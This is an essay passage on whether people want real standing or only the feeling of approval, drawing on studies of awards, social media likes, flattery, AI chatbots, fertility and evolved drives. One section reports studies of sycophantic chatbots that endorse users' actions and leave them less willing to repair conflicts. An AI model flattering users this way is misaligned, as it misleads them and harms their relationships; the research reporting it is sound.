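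In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), the economist Jana Gallus studied about 4,000 newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia. Some, chosen at random, received an award that appeared on their user pages and on a public list of winners. This increased the proportion who were still editing the following month by about 20 per cent, and some of the effect lasted for a year. The award could hardly have helped anyone's career, because it was given to a pseudonym in a community the person had just joined.

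These experiments avoid the main weaknesses of the surveys because they measured what people did, used randomly chosen recipients, and took place where respect brought few practical benefits. The results aren't entirely consistent, though. In 2014, Restivo and van de Rijt reported another experiment in which barnstars increased the work of very active editors but not of less active ones, who became more likely to leave. Perhaps an award from a stranger means little to someone who isn't yet committed to the community, but that doesn't easily fit Gallus's results, because the newcomers in that experiment were hardly committed either.

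The awards are also less foreign to human psychology than the website is. Wikipedia's editors invented the barnstar because they expected people to enjoy it, and its friendly message would please someone who had learned to like approval in person. The recipient also learns that her work is useful, which might encourage her even if she didn't care about her standing. Researchers could separate these explanations by sending the same message privately to some newcomers and displaying it publicly for others. If the newcomers wanted status, the public version should keep more of them editing.

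## Do people want status itself or the feeling of being admired?

A Wikipedia newcomer who receives an award gains a little standing among other editors and also enjoys being thanked. Because the two usually come together, people would behave in much the same way whether they were driven to seek real standing (what others actually think of them) or felt approval (the sense that others think well of them).

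### Separating standing from approval

Suppose an actor learns that the theatre paid the audience to clap. If he wants status, the applause should lose most of its appeal, because it isn't evidence of what anybody thinks of him. If he wants the feeling of being admired, it should still please him somewhat, and he might settle for paid applause if it were easier to get. A drive for status should also lead people to work for respect they will never see expressed, such as that of readers after their death.

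Work for posthumous fame is weaker evidence that people want status itself than it seems. On Byrnes's account, merely imagining approval is rewarding, so a novelist can enjoy her future readers' admiration today. Hypothetical choices have a similar problem. Suppose we ask her whether she would rather be respected while believing herself despised, or despised while believing herself respected. She knows the truth about both lives when she imagines them, and the thought of being despised is unpleasant now, so she may choose real respect even if her brain rewards only the feeling of approval. Seeing whether people accept praise they know to be false is more informative.

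### Paying for applause

Huberman, Loch and Önçüler (2004), in *Status as a Valued Resource*, tested whether people would give up money for a symbol of rank. An earlier working paper by Huberman and colleagues describes the American part of the experiment, in which students played in groups of four with 30 cards each. Each player sent some cards to the experimenter, who mixed the group's cards and drew one to choose a winner. Only the winner entered a lottery for $20, with a chance of winning equal to the fraction of the 30 cards he or she had kept. Forty-four students played just this game. For the other 36, the experimenter also promised to announce the winner of the card draw publicly and encouraged the rest of the group to congratulate the winner.

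A player who sends x cards, while the other three send S cards between them, can expect to win

20 × x/(x + S) × (30 − x)/30 dollars.

If all four players care only about money, each should send about 13 cards. The students sent 16.09 on average without the announcement and 17.72 with it. When the other players each send 16.09, sending 1.63 more cards lowers a player's expected winnings from $2.32 to $2.20, so the students paid about 12 cents for a better chance of applause. Only the men sent more, going from 16.68 cards to 19.70, while the women stayed at about 15.3. One of the four women who won said she was a bit embarrassed.

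Huberman and colleagues conclude that people value status for itself, because the student players separated afterwards and could not use their reputation for anything. This is some evidence against the view that people want respect only for the influence it brings. But a desire to feel admired explains the result at least as well as a desire for standing does. A random draw chose the winner, the others clapped because the experimenter had encouraged them to, and the group then dissolved, so it is hard to see what standing the winner had gained. The announcement may also have suggested to the players that the first round was the important one.

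The 2004 version covers five cultures, and *status as valued resource* (2010), a reposted summary of an interim version, names Hong Kong, Turkey, the United States and Germany. People gave up some money for status in all of them. This tendency was stronger in cultures that score high on Hofstede's power distance index, which measures how far people accept unequal power, but with only five cultures, other differences between the samples could explain the pattern. The desire for a public display of status also varied strongly across cultures. If people somewhere paid to win but disliked having their win announced, applause would not explain their choice, although they might be seeking respect through modesty.

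### Likes as rewards

A rat that can press a lever whenever it wants presses faster when food arrives at a higher rate, because each pause costs it more. In the simplest form of the theory, an animal that leaves a gap τ between presses pays an effort cost of C/τ for hurrying and loses Rτ by waiting, where R is the average rate of reward. The total cost is lowest when

τ = √(C/R),

so a fourfold increase in reward should halve the gap.

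*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) applied a learning model of this kind to more than a million posts, with likes as the reward instead of food. The posts came from 4,168 users of Instagram and of forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a constant posting rate did. Instagram users posted again about 18 per cent sooner, or roughly eight hours sooner, when they had recently received many likes. In an experiment, 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that seemed to come from other participants. They waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts when each post earned 0–9 likes than when it earned 10–19.

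A model that assumes a constant posting rate is easy to outperform. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users posted. Models that combined reward learning with habit fitted best, and also fitted better than the model of Lindström and colleagues. The most frequent posters showed more signs of habit, so someone who posts constantly may not be pursuing status or approval at that moment. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) found that adolescents on Instagram responded more to likes than adults did, and that in an experiment a drop in likes lowered adolescents' mood more.

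These studies support the view that simple rewards plus learning explain much of online behaviour. They don't rule out a desire for standing, because a gardener who wanted other gardeners' respect would also post more when they liked her photographs. The meme experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations, since its participants could gain little standing in 25 minutes, but they presumably believed that real people liked their posts. Researchers could repeat it and tell half the participants that a program generated the likes at random. If those participants still posted faster when they got more likes, they would not be doing it for standing.

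### Praise that people know to be empty

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, ran a similar test with praise. Their 41 participants each thought of an animal, and a computer tried to identify it by asking questions. Some participants received praise presented as sincere, some received flattery that they knew had nothing to do with their performance, and others received neutral feedback. The flattered participants felt better, rated their own performance more highly and thought better of the computer than the neutral group did. Their responses were much like those of the participants given sincere praise. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a later book by Nass, reports that people liked a flattering computer as much as an accurate one, and thought it just as smart, even though the researchers had told them it couldn't evaluate their work.

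This is what we would expect if people want felt approval, but the 1997 experiment was small and relied on self-reports. Chiasson (2004) found little evidence of such effects in children, who responded positively whether or not the computer praised them.

Adults discount flattery more when they can see what the flatterer wants. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* describes experiments by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta in which people read an advertisement for a new department store that praised their sense of style. Nearly all of them recognised it as a sales trick and allowed for this in their considered opinion of the store. Their immediate reactions were more favourable and better predicted whether they said they would shop there. According to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, one of these studies involved 55 students, whom the researchers asked about the store again three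 days later. The experiments did not measure what people bought.

A shop's flattery worked better on people who had just written about something they wanted to change in themselves than on people who had written about a trait they valued. The flattered people may therefore have wanted to think well of themselves rather than to have the shop's approval. Self-esteem is a third possible target, but it is hard to separate from felt approval because people often judge themselves by how they expect others to see them.

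In a 1990 study by William Swann and others, participants with a poor opinion of themselves chose between someone who had evaluated them favourably and someone whose unfavourable evaluation matched their own. They tended to prefer the favourable evaluator when rushed and the unfavourable one when they had time to think. So praise seems to attract people quickly, and they discount it only on reflection. Similarly, diet lemonade doesn't taste less sweet to someone who learns that it contains no sugar. The learned predictors that Byrnes describes would explain the quick attraction, but a drive aimed only at real standing would not.

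### Games, celebrities and imagined audiences

Like obscure hobbies, most other alleged misfires of the status drive could be earning people real status in a small group. A player who spends a thousand hours raising her character's level in an online game may be responding to numbers and titles that resemble a promotion, or she may be earning the respect of her guild, a team of regular players who rely on her. If she wants the guild's respect, she should lose interest when the guild disbands, or follow her friends to another game. If she keeps playing alone just as eagerly, either the levels themselves attract her or she simply enjoys the game.

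Devotion to a distant celebrity is a less obvious case of status-seeking, because the fan gives respect and receives none from the star. A singer who has never heard of the fan offers few of the benefits of staying close to an admired person, so the devotion may be an error caused by seeing the singer's face as often as a friend's. But fans also respect one another for knowing every song or attending every tour, so a fan can gain status among them. Status among fans doesn't explain the devotion of someone who keeps it secret.

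A teenager who imagines a cheering stadium while he plays guitar in his bedroom has no group in which to gain status. He may be enjoying a small reward without gaining any status, or he may be rehearsing, since imagining listeners helps him guess what real ones would enjoy. If he is rehearsing, we would expect him to practise the difficult passages and eventually want to play for people. If he keeps turning down chances to perform because the daydream is enough for him, a desire to feel approval explains his behaviour better, though stage fright would produce much the same behaviour.

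### Approval from a machine

A chatbot can praise someone every day without any human thinking better of her. Our ancestors encountered nothing like this, and it separates approval from standing among other people more completely than a flattering advertisement does.

People like such praise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a flattering or non-flattering chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They were also 10 per cent less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising.

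The reluctance to apologise might mean that they cared less about the other person's regard. But they had also become 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, and people who believe that may expect respect without apologising. Users may also mistake flattery for an honest judgement, in which case they could still be seeking real standing. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports experiments in which people tended to see flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

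Research on AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, mostly concerns loneliness and well-being, not admiration. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence that talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a companion daily helped less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

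The evidence from longer use is mixed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used relationship-seeking AI models. Over four weeks, people's desire to continue became detached from how much they enjoyed the conversations, and there was no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Users also came to see these models as relatively more like friends than tools. This complicates the test, because a user who sees the chatbot as a friend may feel that she has earned its respect.

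For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described theirs in terms of companionship had risen from 173 to 217. Heavier users spent less time with people in person, but the association was weak (standardised coefficient −0.17). Zhang and colleagues measured both in the same survey, so isolation may have led to the chatbot use. Time with people is also a poor measure of the desire for respect, because someone can see friends less while working harder for a promotion.

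People enjoy approval that doesn't raise their standing with others, and many keep coming back for it. The studies do not yet show whether it replaces their pursuit of other people's respect.

### Patterns that would favour each view

If people want the feeling of being admired, heavy users of flattering chatbots should gradually put less effort into impressing other people. They should compete less for promotions and post less for likes, even when they have plenty of time. If people want status itself, these users should treat the chatbot as company or entertainment and compete with people as before. Its praise should please them less as they learn that it praises everybody, and some might prefer a chatbot that praises people more selectively.

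Surveys of users can't settle this, because people who have already given up on human respect may be the ones who turn to chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a better design, in which researchers randomly assigned people to chat with the companion Replika or play word games for three weeks, then tracked how much they continued over the next four. A similar trial could compare a flattering companion with an equally friendly but candid one, then offer participants a chance to work for recognition from other people. It would need about 1,570 people in each group, a little under the total in the four-week trials, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in effort of one tenth of a standard deviation.

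A quicker test would adapt outcome devaluation, using praise instead of food. Participants would spend an hour either receiving praise from a chatbot or having a neutral conversation with it, and then work for praise from people. If the praised participants worked less than the others, the two kinds of praise would seem to satisfy the same desire. If they worked just as hard, this would be evidence that people want status itself, but only if they had enjoyed the chatbot's praise.

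## Does status-seeking still lead to more descendants, and does it matter?

Whether people want real standing or only the feeling of approval, the desire presumably spread because respected ancestors left more descendants. Since then, people could have started pursuing something other than status, or gaining status could have stopped leading to more children. A surgeon who wins the respect of her whole hospital and never has children illustrates the second possibility, because she still pursues status.

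Birth records are direct evidence only about the effect, but they also help to show whether selection could have favoured the drive.

### Men's status before modern contraception

The broadest evidence comes from *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), which combined 288 results from 46 studies of foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers. Von Rueden and Jaeggi chose these societies to limit the influence of contraception and modern medicine. The overall correlation between men's status and their reproductive success was 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

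The studies measured status by physical strength and size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and the correlation was about the same for all four. Only political influence is close to status itself, while the others are traits that tend to earn it. The correlation varied more with the outcome that researchers measured, and with whether men could have several wives (polygyny):

| Outcome | Polygynous societies | Monogamous societies |
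|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success, such as number of wives or affairs | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Survival of children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's quality, such as her health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Status therefore seems to have helped men get partners and have children more than it helped them keep those children alive, although many children die of causes that no father can prevent.

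The correlation between status and reproductive success was similar among foragers (0.18), gardeners (0.17) and farmers (0.18). It was higher among herders (0.29), but not significantly so. This suggests that status already mattered before farming created large inequalities, which would have given selection more time to shape a drive for it. The evidence is indirect, because modern foragers may differ from ancestral ones. The link is also much weaker than in other primates, for which von Rueden and Jaeggi report 0.80 between male rank and mating success on a transformed scale, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66.

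Even a weak link between status and reproduction could have been enough for selection to spread a desire for status. Suppose men in a polygynous society average 4 surviving children, with a standard deviation of 2.5. At a correlation of 0.30, a man whose status is one standard deviation higher has 0.75 more children. If the desire for status correlates at 0.3 with the status men reach, and affects their reproduction only through status, a man whose desire is one standard deviation stronger has about 0.23 more children, or 6 per cent. An advantage of that size could spread a partly heritable desire within a few thousand years. But the correlation between desire and status is an assumption, because the 46 studies recorded how much status men had and not how much they wanted it. Healthy men may also have earned more respect and fathered more children without either causing the other.

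The meta-analysis covered only men. A woman can't have many more children by adding partners, as a man can, so status would have had to help her in other ways, perhaps by bringing food and protection for her children. Women in nonindustrial societies often have important roles in making community decisions and settling disputes, but there is no comparable estimate of how these roles affect how many descendants they have.

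### Did industrial societies break the link?

Daniel Vining's *Social versus reproductive success* (1986) argued that in modern urban societies, wealthier and more successful people have fewer children. He found the opposite pattern only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were unusually high. Vining called the tendency of successful people to have fewer children the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by natural selection. Kanazawa wrote in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?* (2003) that Vining's evidence included the rich and prominent men listed in *Who's Who* and the Forbes 400, who had no more children than average for their generation.

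In 1993, Daniel Pérusse, in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, answered that the link survives in men's sex lives, and that contraception and monogamy stop it from affecting births. He surveyed men in Quebec and estimated how many conceptions each would have caused without contraception:

N = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^k]

Here p is the chance of conception each time a couple has sex, k is the number of times a man has sex with a given partner, and the sum runs over all his partners. If p is 0.03, a man who has sex 100 times with one partner can expect 0.95 conceptions, and one who has sex 25 times with each of four partners can expect 2.13.

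The men's status did not correlate with how many children they had, but Pérusse reports that it explained as much as 62 per cent of the variation in their potential conceptions. That figure is misleading if applied to men in general. Kanazawa gives the correlation for the whole sample as 0.16, or less than 3 per cent of the variation. The 433 participants were acquaintances of students at two universities, and some subgroups contained as few as 8 men.

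Kanazawa repeated the test with a representative American survey. Men with higher incomes reported slightly more sexual partners and slightly more frequent sex, while the incomes of unmarried women had no detectable effect on their number of partners. These results support the direction of Pérusse's finding but not a strong effect, and they depend on men reporting their sex lives accurately.

In the same survey, men's income had a correlation of −0.02 with their number of children, after controlling for whether the men were married. This supports Vining less than it seems to, because richer men were more likely to marry, so the control removes one of the main ways income could lead to children.

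### Income and children in Sweden and Finland

Nordic governments keep registers of nearly everybody's income and children, so studies that use them avoid small samples and faulty memories. Martin Kolk used them in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (2022) to add up the incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 over their working lives.

Men with higher incomes had more children in every generation. Men in the lowest income groups averaged fewer than 1.5 children, while those in the higher groups averaged well over 2. The very richest men born in 1940 averaged nearly 3.5, and the very richest born later averaged nearly 2.5. Much of the pattern is due to childless men having low incomes. Higher income may help men attract partners and so have children, but fatherhood might also lead men to earn more.

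For women, the relationship between income and number of children changed across generations. Among Swedish women born in 1940, those with very low incomes had the most children, while among those born in 1960, those with incomes somewhat above the median did. These incomes include child allowances and parental-leave payments, which go mostly to mothers. Counting only earnings from work, Kolk finds in *Income and fertility* that higher-earning women had fewer children until the generation born in the 1970s.

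Having children seems to lower women's income more than income lowers their fertility, so low earnings among mothers don't necessarily mean that ambitious women avoid having children. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* found that the link between higher income and a lower chance of giving birth was strongest for income in the year before the birth. Income two or three years before had no such link.

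*A matter of time* (Andersson, Jalovaara and colleagues, 2023) followed 219,086 people in Finland, born between 1969 and 1972, up to the age of 46. People who had lived with more partners had more children on average, especially men, but this was mainly due to the roughly 8 per cent who had never lived with a partner. Among the rest, people with more partners had fewer children, except for men in the lowest quarter of incomes. People whose relationships lasted longer had more children. So a modern man with high status may gain descendants by finding a partner and staying with her, whereas Pérusse's calculation gives him a higher score for finding several.

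In other data, more educated men are also generally more likely to have children. *Childlessness Trends at Different Ages by Educational Attainment for Men and Women* (2026) reports that less educated Finnish men are more often childless at 40 and 45. In Japan, according to *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, men with a university degree were more likely to have children in every generation studied except the oldest, born in 1943–47. Among Japanese women born between 1956 and 1970, those with degrees were less likely to have children, but the difference was not significant for women born in 1971–75.

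Income and education are imperfect measures of respect, and Kolk cautions that the Swedish results may apply less to other countries because Sweden supports working parents. Still, Vining's problem no longer applies to Swedish men, if it ever did. The reversal among Swedish women took about 20 years, far too little time for selection to have changed what women want. The effect of status on fertility can therefore change direction while the drive for status stays the same.

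### Falling birth rates

Demographers measure fertility by the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates lasted all her life. A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. *Vauvasampo*, from Finland's family federation Väestöliitto, cites official figures of 1.34 for the European Union in 2024, and recent estimates of about 1.1 for China and 1.9 for India. The global rate has fallen by about 15 per cent since 2010, with declines in about 90 per cent of countries.

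Contraception makes it easier to have a small family, but it doesn't explain why people use it to have fewer children than they could. It also can't be the main reason birth rates have fallen in rich countries since about 2010, because it was widely available there long before then. Some of the fall may not reflect what people want. According to the Max Planck Society's *Too Many Men, Too Few Women* (2025), 29 per cent of Finnish men and 21 per cent of Finnish women are childless, and a shortage of female partners in some regions contributes to childlessness among the men. Kolk suggests that children may be becoming a luxury that not everybody can afford.

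### Have people abandoned fitness?

Nate Soares argues that people regularly give up fitness for other things they want. He imagines offering to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with reasoning that would be more efficient at choosing safe, fertile places to live. He expects her to refuse, even if the change were adjusted so that she lost no appeal to potential mates. Low birth rates only partly support his argument, since some childless people wanted children. People who could easily afford more children are better evidence. The richest Swedish men born after 1940 could have supported far more than two or three children, but few seem to have treated that as a reason to have more.

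Soares's claim is about what individuals want, whereas Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judges success by the outcome for the species. He measures this roughly by the number of copies of human genes, and points out that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. He would also expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by dinosaurs or elephants if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence against that possibility, because perhaps no other species ever became intelligent enough to build a civilisation.

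A commenter objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the population shrinks. A gene whose carriers have 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers will spread to the whole population, even if it lowers everybody's reproduction by up to 10 per cent as it spreads. If the population was previously stable, each generation will then be 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times the size of the last. Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans have succeeded by any reasonable measure. The objection seems right about selection within a species, which is where a human drive for status would have spread. A large population is also weak evidence about motives, since a population can grow because fewer children die.

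By Cannell's measure, falling birth rates are not yet a failure. If the whole world had the European Union's birth rate, each generation would be about 64 per cent as large as the one before, and humanity would lose its 10,000-fold advantage in about 20 generations, or 600 years. Cannell expects genes that make people want children to become more common if other drives stop leading to enough children, and 600 years would allow some selection for such genes. But that selection would be correcting for drives that no longer led to enough children, which is what Soares says has happened.

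Katja Grace, an AI researcher, asks whether people have really forsaken natural selection. She interprets selection broadly, as favouring whatever tends to go on existing, and observes that people care a great deal about survival, including that of their species. On that reading, almost any lasting human concern could count as success, much as a loose definition of status makes it hard for the status drive to fail. Her question is more useful when we ask it about children. Most people still have them, though hardly anyone has as many as they could. Even in Finland, where the birth rate is very low, 71 per cent of men and 79 per cent of women have had at least one child.

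### Old drives and new behaviour

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait in a particular environment, so evolution had no single target for people to abandon. For example, selection can favour bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote when their neighbours are vulnerable, and favour bacteria that make neither when the toxin wastes energy. Similarly, von Rueden and Jaeggi note that warriors had more surviving children among the Yanomamö of the Amazon but not among the Waorani, who also lived by gardening.

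A critic answered that the aim of a game of Go stays the same even when a new opponent calls for different tactics. Likewise, selection still sorts traits by reproduction, whichever traits it favours. Biologists can therefore use fitness as a consistent standard, but Sotala is right that no brain had to contain that standard.

Sotala also thinks people have largely kept their old motives. They still explore, tell stories and seek glory, and he believes most still want children. He accepts that behaviour may drift in a new environment, but denies that human history shows a complete break with what people originally valued. Falling birth rates are the hardest case for him. He replies that they have lasted only a short time and may not continue. That is true, but the trend so far gives his view little support.

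The critic also replied that abstract drives such as curiosity and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do, so new knowledge can lead them to drastically new actions. For most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, but people eventually eradicated smallpox, acting from old motives such as curiosity and altruism. Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood this aim and might have seen the doctors as heroes.

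Both can be right, because the same motive can have a different result when the environment changes. Parents who wanted their family to be respected may once have tried to have many sons. Parents with the same ambition may now have one child so that they can pay for a prestigious school, which reduces the number of their descendants. Von Rueden and Jaeggi mention a general version of this trade-off, in which people limit the size of their families where their children's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth.

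Researchers could test whether people still seek status even where it no longer leads to more children. They could compare a religious community that honours large families with a city that honours careers, measuring how much young adults care about respect before any of them have children. If people seek whatever earns respect locally, those who care most about respect should later have more children than their neighbours in the religious community and fewer in the city.

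## What happens to other evolved drives when the environment changes?

Tyre singled out status as a drive that survived the move to modern life. Whether it is an exception depends on what happened to other drives, including some in animals much simpler than people. For each drive, we need to know which cue it follows, what target that cue used to accompany, and what happened when the environment changed and separated the two.

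### Avoiding incest

Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection should favour people who don't want sex with their siblings. Relatedness is a very abstract target, because nobody can perceive it directly. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposes that the brain estimates it from two cues. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, which for our ancestors was an excellent sign that the baby was her sibling. A younger child never sees his older sister as a newborn, so his brain relies on how many years they live together while growing up. This estimate affects both how much he helps his sister and how much the idea of sex with her disgusts him.

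Lieberman and colleagues tested this with questionnaires from more than 600 people. Among people who had not seen their mother with the newborn sibling, those who had lived with the sibling longer helped them more, felt more disgust at the idea of incest with them and judged incest between other people more harshly. Among people who had seen their mother with the newborn, the length of time they had lived together made no difference. Because helping and disgust followed the same pattern, the researchers conclude that both depend on a single internal estimate of relatedness.

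The estimate seems to respond little to what people know about who their relatives are, which suggests that the drive may not be aimed at the abstract concept of relatedness. Even when participants believed that a sibling was adopted or a step-sibling, the years they had lived together predicted both helping and disgust. People do have the concept and can use it. In *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*, respondents chose which of two described cases of inbreeding to avoid, and their choices closely followed how related the people in each case were. But people's feelings about somebody they grew up with may depend on cues such as the years they lived together.

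Other surveys fit less well. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that the years women had lived with a sister predicted their disgust at incest, but the years with a brother did not, which is roughly the reverse of the earlier result. Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed 1,863 adults and found that closeness in childhood predicted slightly less sexual contact between siblings, but not after they controlled for other factors. But about half of the incidents involved coercion by the survey's definition, so the incidents are poor evidence about attraction.

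Two societies provided a more direct test by raising unrelated children together. Until the mid-twentieth century, many Chinese families adopted a baby girl and raised her as a future wife for their son, which anthropologists call minor marriage. Wolf's *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem* draws on household registers for more than 20,000 marriages in Taiwan. Wives adopted early had 40 per cent lower fertility than women who met their husbands as adults, and their marriages were three times as likely to end in divorce. Among minor marriages alone, wives who arrived before their first birthday had 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage, compared with 265 for wives who arrived at ten.

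Critics have proposed other explanations, which Shor and Simchai (2009) review in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*. Adoption may have traumatised the girls, their new families may have treated them badly, and minor marriages had less prestige. Low prestige can't explain why the age at adoption mattered so much, though a longer period of bad treatment might. Wolf also compared wives who had all arrived as infants, and so had spent their whole childhood in the family. Their fertility was between 179 and 191 when the husband was one to seven years older, but 238 when he was eight years older and less likely to have been her playmate. This comparison is only suggestive, because fertility was lower again at larger age gaps, where Wolf had few marriages.

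The other society was the Israeli kibbutz, a collective farming community where children of the same age used to eat, study and sleep in a shared house. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised this way. Only 14 were between members of the same peer group, whereas he had calculated that there should be roughly 110, or about 4 per cent. According to *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, 12 of the 14 couples were not in the same group until after the age of three.

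These figures are less convincing than they look. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) reports that John Hartung reanalysed the data and found that the number of marriages was close to what chance would produce, given how many other partners were available. People can also feel attracted to someone they don't marry. When Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people raised in kibbutzim, 53 per cent recalled some attraction to at least one peer, 43 per cent recalled indifference and only two people recalled aversion. Many had avoided relationships because they didn't want to harm the group. The interviews didn't compare attraction to peers with attraction to outsiders, so they can't show whether growing up together reduced it. A later survey of only 49 people, by Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel, found that men felt less attracted to women they had lived with for longer,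 but women showed the opposite pattern.

The Taiwanese evidence is much stronger than the Israeli evidence. It supports the existence of a drive that weakens attraction to childhood companions without eliminating it, since minor marriages still produced more than four children on average. These couples knew they were unrelated and that everybody expected them to have children, but this doesn't seem to have removed their reluctance.

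### Sugar and sweeteners

The tongue responds to artificial sweeteners much as it does to sugar, but the mouse gut responds to them differently. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti and colleagues, 2020), mice could choose between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations that made them equally attractive. The mice drank both at similar rates at first, but within 48 hours they drank almost only the glucose. Mice bred without sweet taste receptors also switched, so sweet taste can't explain the change. When the researchers silenced brainstem neurons that respond to sugar in the gut, mice still liked sweet drinks but never came to prefer sugar to sweetener.

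Biologists disagree about how the signal travels. Tan and colleagues traced it through the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem, and found that the nerve showed almost no response to the sweetener. Buchanan and colleagues, in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, found that the nerve responds to sweeteners too. The review *Learning of food preferences* notes that in several earlier experiments, animals learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose even after surgeons had cut branches of the nerve. It also reports that silencing certain cells in the gut lining blocked a learned preference for sugar over sucralose, the sweetener in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

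So a mouse's hunger for sugar corrects itself, which an attraction to sweetness alone would not do. But the gut sensor also relies on a proxy for energy. Mice came to prefer a modified form of glucose that their bodies can't use for energy, just as they came to prefer real glucose. Fructose, which does contain energy, didn't activate the glucose-sensing neurons or create a preference. The drive therefore tracks energy more closely than taste alone would, but it still responds to a particular kind of molecule rather than to energy itself.

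It is unclear how much of this applies to people. Charles Zuker, who led the mouse research, believes humans have essentially the same pathway, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the animal findings don't establish that this mechanism determines what children choose to eat, and experiments that try to teach adults to prefer flavours paired with calories have given mixed results. Many people drink diet lemonade for years without switching to the sugared kind. However, they have usually read the label, and many choose the drink because it has no calories, whereas a mouse has no such reason to resist signals from its gut. A fairer comparison would give people two unlabelled drinks with different flavours, one with sugar and one with sucralose, and see which they chose after a few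 weeks.

The sucralose example still shows that people can want sweetness without wanting energy. But it doesn't show that evolution gave animals no better guide to energy than a taste for sweetness, and the mouse experiments make that unlikely.

A better sensor doesn't help when there is too much real sugar. Tan and colleagues note that the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and now eats more than 100. The gut signal may make this worse, because it strengthens the preference for sugar whether or not the body needs more. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* describes a similar signal for fat. People still get the energy that the drive targets, but more energy no longer improves their health or fertility.

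### Beetles, bottles and attraction

In September 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* explains that the males fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females. Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggest in *Beetles on the Bottle* that the colour of the bottles and the light reflecting from small bumps in the glass attracted the males. To test the attraction, they laid four bottles on open ground. According to their report, quoted in KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), two bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and six males mounted the bottles in all. None left until the researchers removed it, and one stayed while ants were biting it.

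Human attraction is far more flexible. A man who finds a photograph arousing doesn't mistake it for a woman, and he usually still wants a partner who responds to him. But knowledge seems to change what he does more than what attracts him. Tyre made this point about infertile women. Couples also don't generally stop wanting each other after a vasectomy or menopause, though this is only an everyday observation. Researchers could show people photographs with short biographies, mention infertility in a random half of the biographies, and ask separately how attractive each person is and whether they would consider marrying that person. If infertility lowered only the willingness to marry, people would be using the knowledge in their plans while their attraction followed other cues.

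### Which animals escape

Biologists call the beetle's predicament an evolutionary trap. *Ecological evolutionary traps* defines this as a sudden change that breaks the link between a cue an animal uses to make a decision and the outcome that normally followed, so that responding to the cue reduces survival or reproduction. Researchers predict that animals are more likely to fall into a trap that closely resembles a cue they relied on in the past, especially if the cue was very reliable (National Geographic, 2013). Microplastics seem to fit this prediction because, according to *Can Fish Escape the Evolutionary Trap Induced by Microplastics?*, fish are more likely to take in particles that share more cues with their former prey.

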